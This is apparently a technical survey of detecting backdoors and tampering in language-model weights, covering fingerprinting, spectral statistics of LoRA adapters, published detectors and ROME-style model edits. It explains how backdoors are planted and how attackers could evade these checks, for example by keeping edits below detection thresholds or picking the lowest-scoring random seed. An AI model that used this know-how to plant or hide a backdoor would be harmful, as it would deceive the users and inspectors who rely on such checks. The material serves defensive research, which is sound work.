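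The similarity score is less reliable on its own. Llama-7b scored 0.92 against Llama-2-7b, which Meta trained separately, while a merged model scored 0.80 to 0.87 against the models that went into it. Any threshold low enough to match the merged model with its sources would also match Llama-7b with Llama-2-7b. AWM gave the two Llama models a similarity of less than 1%.

*Who Built This Model?* (2026) uses an even coarser fingerprint, the squared Frobenius norms of the weight matrices, to sort pairs of models into those with a shared base, those from the same series and those with independent origins.

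### Why a match doesn't clear a model

A match with a trusted base doesn't show that the weights are sound, because a fingerprint that survives fine-tuning has to be insensitive to changes as large as those fine-tuning makes, and a targeted edit can be much smaller.

GhostSpec gives a score of 0.9761 to a rescaled copy of Llama-2-7b that behaves exactly like the original, and 0.9760 to Vicuna. A version with 70% of its weights pruned (set to zero) and some retraining afterwards still scores 0.9653. This makes GhostSpec excellent for catching copiers, but it also means that someone could make enormous changes to the weights without losing the match.

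Zhang and colleagues added random noise to every weight of Llama-2-7b. When the noise was as large as the weights' own standard deviation, cosine similarity fell to 0.70, but their fingerprint still gave a similarity score of 0.97 to 0.98. A model with that much noise would almost certainly no longer write sensible text or be safe to use.

A fingerprint may leave out some of the model's weights. GhostSpec uses only the attention matrices, and AWM uses only Q, K and the word embeddings. An attacker could rewrite the feed-forward matrices, where several well-known editing methods make their changes, without altering either score. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, also called modelDNA, covers more kinds of matrix but saves time by reading only 100 to 300 MB of a 15 GB model, so the comparison may miss an edit to the other 98% or more.

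Even comparing every weight wouldn't show how a model had been changed if the result were a single similarity score. Bin Adil and Aamir found a cosine similarity of 0.9998 between Llama-2-7b and an ordinary fine-tune of it, Nous-Hermes-llama-2-7b, which was so high that their tool, modelDNA, labelled the fine-tune a quantized copy. A real 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against its original. The fine-tune differed from its original by roughly 2% of the size of the weights, while rounding made the 4-bit copy differ by roughly 6%. Bin Adil and Aamir acknowledge that at 4 bits and below, modelDNA can't reliably distinguish a light fine-tune from a quantized copy.

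Tanveer's backdoor in Phi-2, which altered roughly 5,600 weights, would be even harder to notice this way. Even if each of those weights had moved by ten standard deviations, a very large change for a single weight, the cosine similarity to the original would still be about 0.9999, higher than that of the legitimate Nous-Hermes model.

Tests against deliberate evasion don't help much either. Wang and colleagues tried to train a small Llama model so that its singular values moved away from the original's, but found it hard to move them far without making the model worse. That is reassuring for someone who suspects theft, because a thief wants to hide where the model came from. But a person planting a backdoor usually doesn't, because a close match with a respected base model makes the download look more trustworthy.

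Bin Adil and Aamir's tool accordingly reports at most that the weights are "statistically consistent with derivation from" a given model. For the user with the chat model, a match with Llama-2-7b still confirms that it is the right original to subtract, and the search for an edit can start there. If the weights match a different base, the uploader has misdescribed the model, and the user has a good reason not to run it.

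## Spectral statistics and their record on adapters

Subtracting the correct original model's weights from a suspect model's gives a matrix of differences, ΔW, for each weight matrix. There are millions of differences, too many to read individually, so most checks reduce each ΔW to a few numbers, many of them based on its singular values. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues explain that these numbers might reveal a backdoor because a backdoor usually links one trigger to one response. Learning that link should put much of the change into a single strong direction, whereas ordinary training on varied text should spread it more evenly.

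### What the statistics measure

Write the singular values of a matrix as σ₁, σ₂, …, σᵣ, from largest to smallest. Two common statistics measure the matrix's size: σ₁ itself and the Frobenius norm, √(σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σᵣ²). Several others describe the shape of the spectrum, meaning how evenly the total is spread over the singular values:

- *Concentration*, also called sharpness, is the largest value's share of the sum: C = σ₁ / (σ₁ + … + σᵣ).
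- *Cumulative energy* is the share of the squared values that belongs to the top k: E(k) = (σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (σ₁² + … + σᵣ²).
- *Spectral entropy* uses every value's share of the sum, pᵢ = σᵢ / (σ₁ + … + σᵣ). The formula is H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + pᵣ ln pᵣ). Entropy is zero if there is only one nonzero value and reaches its maximum, ln r, if all r values are equal.
- *Effective rank*, e^H, turns the entropy into a rough count of the directions that matter.
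- *Stable rank* is a similar count based on squares: (σ₁² + … + σᵣ²) / σ₁².

Suppose two versions of ΔW each have four nonzero singular values. The first spectrum is flat, and a single value dominates the second.

| Statistic | Flat: 5, 5, 5, 5 | Dominated: 9, 3, 3, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | 5 | 9 |
| Frobenius norm | √100 = 10 | √100 = 10 |
| Concentration | 5/20 = 0.25 | 9/16 = 0.56 |
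| Cumulative energy of the top value | 25/100 = 25% | 81/100 = 81% |
| Cumulative energy of the top two | 50/100 = 50% | 90/100 = 90% |
| Spectral entropy | ln 4 = 1.39 | 1.12 |
| Effective rank | 4 | 3.1 |
| Stable rank | 4 | 1.2 |

The second spectrum has shares of 0.5625, 0.1875, 0.1875 and 0.0625, so its entropy is 0.324 + 0.314 + 0.314 + 0.173, or about 1.12.

The two matrices have the same Frobenius norm, so a check that used only the norm couldn't distinguish them. The shape statistics, in contrast, can't detect a change in overall scale. Doubling every number in a matrix doubles σ₁ and the Frobenius norm but leaves concentration, energy, entropy and both ranks unchanged. This can be an advantage, because a legitimate choice such as a larger training step can make all of ΔW bigger.

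An inspector who has a reference can also compare two whole spectra. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence does this with the shares p of the suspect's spectrum and the shares q of the reference's:

D(p‖q) = p₁ ln(p₁/q₁) + … + pᵣ ln(pᵣ/qᵣ)

It is zero if the two sets of shares are identical. With the dominated spectrum as the suspect and the flat one as the reference, it comes to 0.262. Swapping them gives 0.288, so the result depends on which spectrum is the reference. It also becomes infinite if the reference has a zero where the suspect doesn't. The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence avoids both problems by comparing each spectrum with m, the average of the two:

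JS = ½ D(p‖m) + ½ D(q‖m)

This is 0.065 for the two example spectra and cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.693. Both divergences use only the shares, so a change in overall size doesn't affect them.

Kurtosis often appears alongside these statistics, but it is usually computed from the matrix's entries instead of its spectrum. It is the average fourth power of the entries' distances from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. Normally distributed entries have a kurtosis of 3, and a few extreme entries push it much higher. (Some papers subtract 3 and report the result as excess kurtosis.) For example, a 10-by-10 matrix with a single 10 and 99 zeros has one nonzero singular value, equal to 10, and so does a 10-by-10 matrix that alternates between 1 and −1 like a chessboard. Every statistic in the table above is therefore the same for both, but the first has a kurtosis of 98 and the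 second has a kurtosis of 1.

Spectra also leave out the directions that go with the singular values, which can show what a change is about. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) describes a way to screen image-generator adapters, without producing any images, for those made to generate child sexual abuse material. The method uses u₁, the output direction that belongs to σ₁, because it reflects the subject of the training images. Rescaling the adapter, adding noise or storing it with fewer bits changes u₁ very little.

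### The whole matrix or only the change

A statistic can give very different results for the full matrix W and for the difference ΔW. Suppose W has 4,096 singular values, one equal to 20 and the rest equal to 1. An attacker adds a ΔW with a single nonzero singular value of 0.5, which raises one of the 1s to 1.5. The concentration of W falls from 0.48603% to 0.48597%, and its Frobenius norm grows by about 0.014%. ΔW itself has a concentration of 100% and an entropy of zero. Other matrices behave similarly, because mathematical bounds limit how far a small ΔW can move the singular values of W.

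An experiment in the TrojAI programme suggests how much subtracting a reference model helps. Reese and colleagues tested a detector with and without this step, using individual weights instead of spectral statistics. The detector uses a labelled set of models to pick the 25 matrices or other tensors that best separate clean models from tampered ones. It then picks the 1,000 most informative weights within them and fits a simple classifier. Subtraction raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.96 in one round on object detection, from 0.97 to 0.99 on image recognition and from 0.90 to 0.97 on question answering. It made no difference in two rounds on game-playing models. In another object-detection round, the detector performed close to chance with or without subtraction.

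Subtracting one model's weights from another's requires the models to share a starting point. When two people train the same kind of model from scratch, the neurons end up in different orders, so comparing weights position by position makes little sense. On small digit classifiers trained this way, the detector had an AUC of only 0.54. Sorting the weights in each tensor by size before comparing them raised it to 0.87. When the models had a common base, sorting lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80 for one type of image model, because it discards each weight's position. Singular values don't need sorting, because reordering a matrix's rows or columns leaves them unchanged.

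A LoRA adapter is the most convenient case for a spectral check because it contains only the change to the weights, without the large, unrelated W that would obscure the signal. If the uploader has merged the adapter into a full model by adding BA to W, the inspector has to subtract the base model first, and rounding during the merge will have added a little noise in every direction.

An adapter's spectrum also takes little compute to find. At rank 16, ΔW has at most 16 nonzero singular values, however large the matrix is. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues compute them without forming ΔW. They factor B into a matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors and a 16-by-16 matrix R₁, then factor the transpose of A the same way to get R₂. Matrices with perpendicular unit columns preserve lengths, so the small product R₁R₂ᵀ has the same nonzero singular values as BA.

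Whoever makes a backdoored adapter has usually trained it on a legitimate task at the same time, so ΔW contains the effects of both. The spectral check works only if the backdoor changes the statistics by more than they vary among benign adapters.

### A perfect score on three model families

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues built their detector for three small language models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B. For each of the attention matrices Q, K, V and O in layer 21, it computes five statistics of ΔW: the largest singular value, Frobenius norm, concentration, entropy and kurtosis of the entries. The detector puts the resulting 20 numbers per adapter on a common scale, then applies logistic regression, which multiplies each number by a learned coefficient and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1.

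For each model family, the researchers calibrated the detector on 400 clean and 100 tampered adapters. The clean adapters were trained on eight different datasets, with 50 adapters for each, covering tasks such as arithmetic, programming and judging whether film reviews were positive or negative. The researchers then tested the detector on another 50 clean and 50 tampered adapters, and it classified all 100 correctly in every family.

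None of the five statistics could have done this alone. The table gives each one's AUC on the calibration adapters, averaged over the four matrices.

| Statistic of ΔW | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Frobenius norm | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Concentration | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Spectral entropy | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Kurtosis of entries | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.79 |

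Shape was more informative than size, as the theory of a single strong direction predicts. But the researchers calculated each AUC in whichever direction gave the higher figure, because tampering can raise a statistic in one model and lower it in another. A statistic therefore scores just as well if its values are lower in tampered adapters than in clean ones, and the lowest possible AUC is 0.5. As a result, the table supports the theory less strongly than it first seems to.

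To test the theory more directly, the researchers took the strongest direction of ΔW for Llama's O matrix and listed the 20 tokens it promoted most. They recorded the position of the first token that began to spell "HACKED", the backdoor's response, or 21 if there was none. Clean adapters averaged 21. Tampered ones averaged 4.75 when 5% of the training data was poisoned, 9.59 at 3% and 20.35 at 1%. The strongest direction therefore often carries the backdoor's response at the higher rates, but almost never at 1%. The detector still caught every tampered adapter in a test set that covered the same range of rates, so it is probably responding to something less obvious when the strongest direction doesn't carry the response. Nobody has shown what that is or whether other ways of planting a backdoor would produce it.

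The layer also mattered. The researchers combined four measures of how well clean and tampered adapters separate, some of which require running the model, into a score from 0 to 1. The score was 0.27 for adapters in layer 3, 0.07 in layer 9 and 0.79 in layer 21, which they then used for everything else. Rank had a smaller effect. Between ranks 8 and 32, scores at ranks other than their usual 16 ranged from 0.61 to 0.75.

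### When size worked better than shape

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, found almost the opposite pattern. Lelle trained adapters for Qwen 2.5 1.5B to recognize prompt injections, which are inputs that try to override a model's instructions. The backdoor made the adapter call an injection harmless if it began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to a technical standard. In the first experiment, adding 25 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones made the trigger work every time, while accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed at 96%.

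These adapters changed all seven weight matrices in each of 28 layers, 196 in total. For each matrix, Lelle divided the Frobenius norm of ΔW by the square root of its number of entries, which gives the typical size of an entry. The standard deviation of these sizes across the 196 matrices perfectly separated 30 tampered adapters from 4 clean ones. Measures of how far the leading singular value stands out had AUCs of only 0.52 to 0.64.

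Lelle concludes that the backdoor enlarges the update across many matrices instead of concentrating it in a few directions. That is a little too strong, because the average entropy of the feed-forward matrices was lower in tampered adapters, with an AUC of 0.92, but size was clearly the better indicator of tampering. One reason may be that these adapters included feed-forward matrices, whose norms were 1.9% to 2.9% higher in the tampered group. The norms of the attention matrices, the only ones that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used, differed by 0.4% to 1.4%.

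Although the separation was perfect, the lowest tampered adapter scored only about 1% above the highest clean one. With only four clean adapters as the reference, the expected false-positive rate is one in five, far too high for screening.

Some of Lelle's other results suggest that the statistic doesn't measure the backdoor itself. Three adapters trained with 3, 5 and 10 poisoned examples had no working backdoor, since the trigger succeeded no more often than on a clean adapter, yet all three scored above the clean range. The one with 10 poisoned examples scored higher than the average adapter with 20, whose backdoor worked most of the time. Detecting a failed attack might be useful to an inspector, but these scores could also mean that a small amount of odd but innocent training data would cause a false alarm.

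The result didn't carry over to a larger model. When Lelle repeated the experiment on Qwen 2.5 7B with 4 clean and 19 tampered adapters, the AUC fell from 1.00 to 0.64. Eleven of the tampered adapters scored below the highest-scoring clean one. The best of the 19 statistics that Lelle had tried on the smaller model reached an AUC of 0.70 and caught 9 of the tampered adapters with no false alarms. The backdoor was easier to plant than in the smaller model, and 15 poisoned examples gave a success rate of 96%.

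The likely cause is the random seed, which sets the adapter's starting weights, the order of the training data and the choice of examples to poison. On the larger model, changing the seed moved the statistic by up to 6.4 × 10⁻⁶, while going from no poisoned examples to the maximum with the same seed moved it by at most 2.7 × 10⁻⁶. Lelle estimates that poisoning shifted the statistic on average by about four times the standard deviation among clean adapters on the smaller model, but by only a quarter of it on the larger one. More clean references would allow a more precise estimate of this noise but wouldn't reduce the noise itself.

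On a third model, Llama 3.2 1B, the spread of the norms had an AUC of 0.56, but their average perfectly separated three clean adapters from three tampered ones. With groups that small, a random score for each adapter would separate them perfectly, in one direction or the other, 10% of the time, and Lelle had several statistics to choose from. It would take more adapters to tell whether the average norm works on this model.

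The threshold also depends on the adapter's rank. On the 1.5B model, the statistic still separated clean from tampered adapters at ranks 8 and 32. But the threshold for rank 16 missed every tampered adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. Rank is easier to correct for than the seed, because the adapter's configuration file gives the rank and an inspector can calibrate a separate threshold for each one.

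Lelle also ran the adapters on injections that began with 20 different phrases. The threshold from the smallest Qwen model worked unchanged on the other two models, though Lelle tested only one clean adapter on each. The test had an advantage because the phrases included other RFC references, which were close to the right trigger and also set off the backdoor. Without any RFC references, the test missed four or five of the 30 tampered adapters on the smallest model, depending on the statistic used.

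### Attacks the detector has not seen

A detector calibrated on labelled examples may learn features specific to one attack rather than features common to backdoors. *PEFTGuard* (2024) trains a neural network on the raw Q and V changes instead of summarizing ΔW. On adapters for Llama-2-7B, it was right 98% to 100% of the time across several attacks when the training examples included the attack being tested.

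*Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) tested detection when the attack is new, using PADBench, a library of 13,300 adapters released with PEFTGuard. Its own detector, also called Z-PEFT, computes spectral statistics separately for each attention head, one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer. In Llama-2-7B, each matrix divides into 32 blocks of rows, one per head. For each block, Z-PEFT records the eight largest singular values and eight summaries, including concentration, entropy, stable rank and kurtosis (here of the singular values, not the entries). A logistic regression combines the values from all the blocks into a score.

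On new adapters made with familiar attacks and settings, Z-PEFT had an AUC of 0.9986. The table shows the average AUC of three detectors on unfamiliar attacks. All the adapters in these tests classify news stories by topic, and the four attacks differ in how they disguise the trigger, for example as an inserted sentence, a grammatical pattern or a writing style.

| Calibrated on | Z-PEFT | PEFTGuard | Earlier version of the detector by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues |
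|---|---|---|---|
| One attack, tested on another | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| Three attacks, tested on the fourth | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.47 |

Z-PEFT did best, but the gap between an AUC of 0.87 and one of 0.9986 matters to somebody who needs very few false alarms. PEFTGuard was at a disadvantage in the second test because the researchers limited its training to 24 hours, enough for almost three passes through the data, while Z-PEFT needed 31 minutes.

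The poor results in the last column are not only due to the attacks being new to the detector. When Pitzalis and colleagues calibrated and tested it on the same attack, it still scored only 0.41 to 0.64 on the three attacks for which they clearly report this. The information it uses apparently wasn't enough to identify these adapters under any calibration. This was the first version of the detector, which combined the attention matrices before computing its statistics. The later version keeps them separate, and PADBench can't test that version as published because the library contains only Q and V. The results therefore don't refute the later version's perfect scores, but they show that a closely related method can fail on adapters made by others.

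Z-PEFT also did poorly on some unfamiliar attacks and adapters. In a broader test with several tasks and kinds of adapter, its AUC on one unfamiliar attack, Alpaca, was 0.635. It handled unfamiliar ranks well, with an AUC of at least 0.96 for every rank from 8 to 2,048. It also handled most unfamiliar variants of LoRA, but not AdaLoRA, which gives some matrices a higher rank than others during training. When the calibration set contained no AdaLoRA adapters, the AUC on them was 0.26, meaning that Z-PEFT usually rated clean adapters as more suspicious than tampered ones. With AdaLoRA examples in the calibration set, the AUC was 1.0.

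Pitzalis and colleagues also report accuracies, but they set the threshold using the true number of tampered adapters in each test. A real inspector doesn't know this number, so the detector would be less accurate in use.

### Full models

The TrojAI detector based on simple weight statistics analyzed whole models rather than adapters. Its statistics included norms, kurtosis, stable rank and entropy, and sometimes the singular values. It had AUCs of 0.99 and 0.95 on game-playing models, but its results on malware, language and object detection were mixed.

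The detectors also made some very confident mistakes, which these AUCs don't show. TrojAI also scored detectors by cross-entropy, which penalizes a wrong answer more heavily the more confident it is. Lower is better, and a detector that gave every model a 50% probability of tampering would score 0.69. In the last malware round, the weight-statistics detector had an AUC of 0.72 but a cross-entropy of 0.97. It ranked the models better than chance, but its probabilities scored worse than assuming 50% for every model.

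Reese and colleagues offer another reason why detection became less accurate as models grew. When a model has far more weights than its task requires, a backdoor can be spread across many of them in changes small enough to be hidden by normal variation. On larger models, teams had more success with trigger inversion, which runs the model and searches for an input that sets off the hidden behaviour.

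*SilentCall* (2026) reports more encouraging results for full fine-tunes with hidden tool-call backdoors, in which a trigger makes the model issue commands to other software. It uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic to compare the distribution of weights in a fine-tuned matrix with that in the original. For any cutoff, a certain share of each matrix's weights lies below it, and the KS statistic is the largest difference between the two shares at any cutoff. In both models tested, every matrix measured had a higher KS value after poisoned training than after benign training.

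The largest KS value was still 1.25 to 1.95 times as high in the poisoned models as in benign models trained for the same number of steps, so the difference was not just due to longer training, which also moves the weights further. The suggested threshold is a ratio of 1.3, so the weakest of these matched cases would have passed. The check also requires a benign fine-tune made in a comparable way, which somebody who downloads a stranger's model rarely has. And because KS does not depend on where each weight sits in the matrix, swapping two weights leaves it unchanged even if the swap alters the model's behaviour.

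Honest training can also produce a concentrated or unusually large ΔW. Tanveer tested three models derived from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a rule that flags extreme weight differences or a concentrated spectrum. The rule flagged one with edited feed-forward matrices and one with poisoned training data, but it also flagged the third, a benign adaptation. Three models are too few to establish an error rate.

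### Training recipes and attackers outside the tests

Public adapters vary much more than the ones in the perfect-score experiment. People who share adapters choose their own ranks, learning rates, training lengths and target matrices, and often change every layer. Each of these choices can affect ΔW, and Lelle's results show that rank alone can make a threshold useless.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues compared the average statistics of 2,104 adapters across the three base-model families and found that family affected these statistics more than tampering did. Each new family therefore needs its own labelled set.

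None of these tests of adapters involved an adaptive attacker, one who knows the check and tries to pass it. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues note that such an attacker could add a penalty during training to spread the malicious change over more matrices or singular values. They expect this to weaken the backdoor somewhat but didn't measure by how much. Pitzalis and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could imitate the spectra of clean adapters.

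An attacker with a copy of the detector might evade it without a new training method, by training the same backdoor with several random seeds and uploading whichever version scores lowest. In Lelle's experiment on the 7B model, every tampered adapter trained with seed 1 scored below the highest-scoring clean adapter, although nobody had chosen that seed to evade detection.

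## Why a targeted edit barely moves whole-matrix statistics

The backdoors in the adapter tests came from training on poisoned data. An attacker can also calculate a change to a weight matrix that produces the wanted behaviour and add it directly, without training. This change can be so small relative to the matrix that statistics of the full matrix barely change.

### How ROME calculates an edit

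Researchers developed model editing to correct facts in a model without retraining it. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which many later methods extend. ROME changes only the second feed-forward matrix of one layer near the middle of the model.

It treats this matrix, W, as a store of key-value pairs. A key, k, is the list of numbers that the layer's neurons produce for a piece of text, and its value is Wk, the list that the matrix produces from them. Suppose an editor wants a model to place the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle. ROME takes three steps:

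1. Find the key. Run the model on the name "Space Needle" after each of 50 short random openings, record the neurons' outputs at the last token of the name, and average them.
2. Find a new value, v\*. Search by gradient descent (many small adjustments) for an output that makes the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing how it completes "Space Needle is a". This step changes no weights.
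3. Calculate the ΔW that makes the matrix turn k into v\*.

The last step has an exact solution:

ΔW = r kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Here r = v\* − Wk is the residual, the difference between the required value and the old one. The matrix C, which Meng and colleagues estimate from Wikipedia, records how strongly, and in what combinations, the neurons respond to ordinary text. The denominator is a single number. Multiplying ΔW by k cancels it and leaves r, so the edited matrix gives Wk + r = v\*, as required.

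Many other matrices would turn k into v\*, but ROME's formula picks the one that disturbs the stored pairs least. It minimizes the squared error between (W + ΔW)K and V while requiring (W + ΔW)k = v\*. The columns of K are the old keys, and the columns of V are their values. Meng and colleagues assume that W already has the smallest possible error on the old pairs. Setting the derivative to zero then gives ΔW·C = Λkᵀ for an unknown list of numbers Λ, and the requirement means that Λ = r / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

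In effect, C makes ROME write the new fact along directions that are seldom active in ordinary text. Suppose a layer has two neurons and the first usually responds three times as strongly as the second, so C has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If the key to edit is (1, 1), the formula gives ΔW = r × (0.1, 0.9). That key receives the full r, since 0.1 + 0.9 = 1, while a common key such as (3, 0) receives only 0.3r. Without C, the formula would give r × (0.5, 0.5) and add 1.5r to the common key.

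Meng and colleagues tested ROME on GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, using 7,500 false statements. After editing, the model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in almost every case, and in 96.4% of cases when the question was rephrased. For closely related subjects that the edit was not supposed to affect, the right answer was more probable than the false one in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing.

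Two later methods, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, insert many facts at once. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the formulas for both. MEMIT puts the keys of all the new facts into one matrix and their residuals into another, then balances fitting the new facts against preserving the old ones instead of fitting the new ones exactly. AlphaEdit adds a projection that removes any part of the edit that would act on the keys it is meant to preserve. In both methods, the rank of ΔW generally equals the number of facts edited.

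Attackers can use the same calculation. BadEdit (2024) used model editing to plant backdoors, where the key has to represent a trigger instead of a building.

### How far an edit can move the singular values

A ROME edit has rank one, because every row of ΔW is a multiple of the same row, kᵀC⁻¹. ΔW therefore has one nonzero singular value, which equals its Frobenius norm. Three classical results limit how much adding ΔW can change the spectrum of W.

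Weyl's inequality, which *Optimal vintage factor analysis with deflation varimax* (2023) states for matrices of any shape, limits each singular value separately:

|σᵢ(W + ΔW) − σᵢ(W)| ≤ σ₁(ΔW)

The singular values of a weight matrix W are the factors by which it stretches vectors along particular directions. An edit ΔW stretches any vector by at most σ₁(ΔW), its largest singular value, so adding ΔW to W changes each of W's singular values by at most σ₁(ΔW).

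Mirsky's inequality limits all the shifts together. *A note on perturbation analysis for T-product based tensor singular values* (2021) gives a general form that covers the Frobenius norm, written here as ‖ ‖. If dᵢ is the shift in the i-th singular value, then

d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ² ≤ ‖ΔW‖²

An edit can change one singular value a lot or many of them slightly, but it can't change many of them a lot.

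The third result, interlacing, depends on the rank of the change and not its size. A rank-one change keeps each singular value between the old neighbours on either side of it:

σᵢ₊₁(W) ≤ σᵢ(W + ΔW) ≤ σᵢ₋₁(W)

Only the largest singular value can rise without limit, because it has no upper neighbour. Interlacing also means that the number of singular values above any cutoff changes by at most one, so in a matrix with 4,096 of them, the share above any cutoff can shift by no more than 0.024 percentage points.

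The slanting matrix M, with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), illustrates all three. It is the identity matrix, whose singular values are both 1, plus a rank-one matrix of size 1. The singular values of M are 1.618 and 0.618, so they moved by 0.618 and 0.382, both less than 1. The squares of these shifts add up to 0.53, also less than 1, and one new singular value is above 1 while the other is below it.

### When the norm hardly changes

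The change in the Frobenius norm depends on the size of the edit and on how far it points in the same direction as W:

‖W + ΔW‖² = ‖W‖² + 2⟨W, ΔW⟩ + ‖ΔW‖²

The middle term multiplies each entry of W by the matching entry of ΔW and adds up the results. If it is zero, the two matrices are orthogonal, and an edit of relative size ε = ‖ΔW‖ / ‖W‖ multiplies the norm by √(1 + ε²), or about 1 + ε²/2 for small ε. Because ε is squared, an edit 1% as large as the matrix raises the norm by only 0.005%, and one 0.1% as large raises it by only 0.00005%.

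Edits aren't always orthogonal to W. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, derive the exact change for a simplified ROME edit in which C is the identity matrix:

‖W + ΔW‖² − ‖W‖² = (|v\*|² − |Wk|²) / |k|²

The Frobenius norm of the matrix grows if the new value is longer than the old one and shrinks if it is shorter. If the two have the same length, the norm doesn't change, however different their directions. For example, if the old value has length 10 and the new one has length 10 but points the opposite way, the residual has length 20, but the edited matrix has the same norm as before.

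### A worked example

A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix W of independent random numbers with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.02 has a Frobenius norm of about 0.02 × 4,096 = 81.9. Suppose an attacker adds a rank-one edit with 1% of that norm, or 0.82, and with directions independent of W.

The edit raises the matrix's norm by 0.005%. The norms of two random matrices drawn in the same way typically differ by several times as much, since the standard deviation of such norms is about 0.017%. An ordinary fine-tune that moved the weights by 2% in random directions would raise the norm by 0.02%, four times as much as the edit.

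For the largest singular value, the classical bounds are too loose to settle the matter. It is about 2.56 in this matrix, and Weyl's inequality would allow an edit of 0.82 to move it by almost a third. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, calculated what happens when the matrix is large and the edit is independent of it. The singular values of a square random matrix fill the range from zero to 2s√n, where s is the standard deviation of the entries and n is the number of rows. Here s√n is 0.02 × 64 = 1.28, which gives the 2.56. An edit of size θ affects the top of this range only if θ is greater than s√n, in which case the largest singular value becomes

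θ + s²n/θ

If θ is below the cutoff, called the Baik-Ben Arous-Péché threshold, the largest singular value stays where it was. The edit's θ is 0.82, well below the cutoff of 1.28. About 60% of the matrix's own singular values are larger than 0.82, so the edit is one more direction among thousands of similar strength.

Below the threshold, the singular vectors don't reveal the edit either, because the strongest direction of the edited matrix has almost no overlap with the direction of the edit. Above the threshold, the squared cosine of the angle between the two directions is 1 − s²n/θ², where 1 would mean that they coincide. The table shows how quickly this value changes as the edit grows.

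| Edit size, as share of the norm of W | Singular value of the edit | Rise in the norm of W | Largest singular value afterwards | Squared cosine with the edit's direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.82 | 0.005% | 2.56 | 0 |
| 2% | 1.64 | 0.02% | 2.64 | 0.39 |
| 5% | 4.10 | 0.12% | 4.50 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 8.19 | 0.50% | 8.39 | 0.98 |

The formulas are exact only for infinitely large matrices, but the error is small at this size. The threshold here is 1.56% of the matrix's norm. In general it is 1/√n of the norm, so in a larger matrix an edit must be smaller relative to the norm to go undetected.

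Statistics that describe the shape of the spectrum are just as insensitive. The 4,096 singular values add up to about 4,450, and the concentration, which is the largest value's share of that sum, is 0.058%. The 1% edit can't change the sum by more than its own size, 0.82. In this random setting it adds only about 0.2, and the concentration stays at 0.058%. The spectral entropy is 8.10, out of a maximum of ln 4,096, or 8.32, and the edit changes it by a few millionths. Even the 10% edit, which more than triples the largest singular value, raises the concentration only to 0.19%.

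ΔW alone, with its single nonzero singular value, still has a concentration of 100% and an entropy of zero.

An edit to scattered weights similarly has little effect on whole-matrix statistics. Tanveer's backdoor changed roughly 5,600 individual weights in Phi-2, and the change needn't have had rank one. If 5,600 weights in the example matrix each moved by 0.02, a full standard deviation, ΔW would have a norm of 0.02 × √5,600, or 1.5. With random signs, that would raise the norm of W by about 0.017%. The largest singular value of ΔW would usually be far below 1.5, because changes scattered over many rows and columns don't reinforce one another.

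### Averaging over layers

Some checks average a statistic over a whole model, which makes the effect of an edit even smaller. Suppose a model has 32 layers with seven matrices each, all like the one above, and the attacker edits one of the 224 matrices. The average norm then rises by 0.005% / 224, or about 0.00002%.

Averaging can hide even an edit that is obvious in its own matrix. The 10% edit raises that matrix's largest singular value from 2.56 to 8.39, but it raises the average over all 224 matrices by only 1%. Averaging also reduces random differences between matrices, but if those differences are independent, it makes them only about 15 times smaller, while it makes the edit's effect 224 times smaller. Taking the maximum over all the matrices instead would preserve the 8.39.

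### Why subtraction makes such a difference

The threshold for detecting an edit is proportional to the size of the random numbers surrounding it. If an inspector subtracts the original weights, W, only the other differences between the two models can still obscure the edit.

Suppose somebody fine-tuned the example matrix before editing it, and the fine-tuning moved the weights by 2% in random directions. Nous-Hermes had moved roughly this far from Llama-2-7b in Bin Adil and Aamir's comparison. The random part of ΔW then has entries of about 0.0004, so the threshold falls from 1.28 to 0.026 and the largest random singular value is about 0.05. An edit of 0.82 is 16 times that singular value. Rounding to 4 bits, which changed the weights of Mistral-7B by roughly 6%, would give a threshold of 0.077 and a largest random singular value of 0.15. The same edit would still be more than five times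 the largest random singular value if the rounding errors behave like random noise.

The argument is weaker for real fine-tuning, which doesn't spread its changes at random. A rank-16 LoRA adapter with the same 2% norm puts all of its change into 16 directions. If these were equally strong, each would have a singular value of 0.41, half that of the edit. They are usually unequal, so the strongest could easily match the edit. Subtraction always removes W, but the edit stands out only if the legitimate changes contain no directions as strong.

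### Where the random model fails

Trained weight matrices aren't random. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) describe the weights of the image classifiers they studied as concentrated in a few directions that depend on the data, on top of a bulk that is nearly the same in every direction. If language models are similar, their largest singular values lie well above the bulk. An edit could then exceed the threshold and still be weaker than several directions learned in training.

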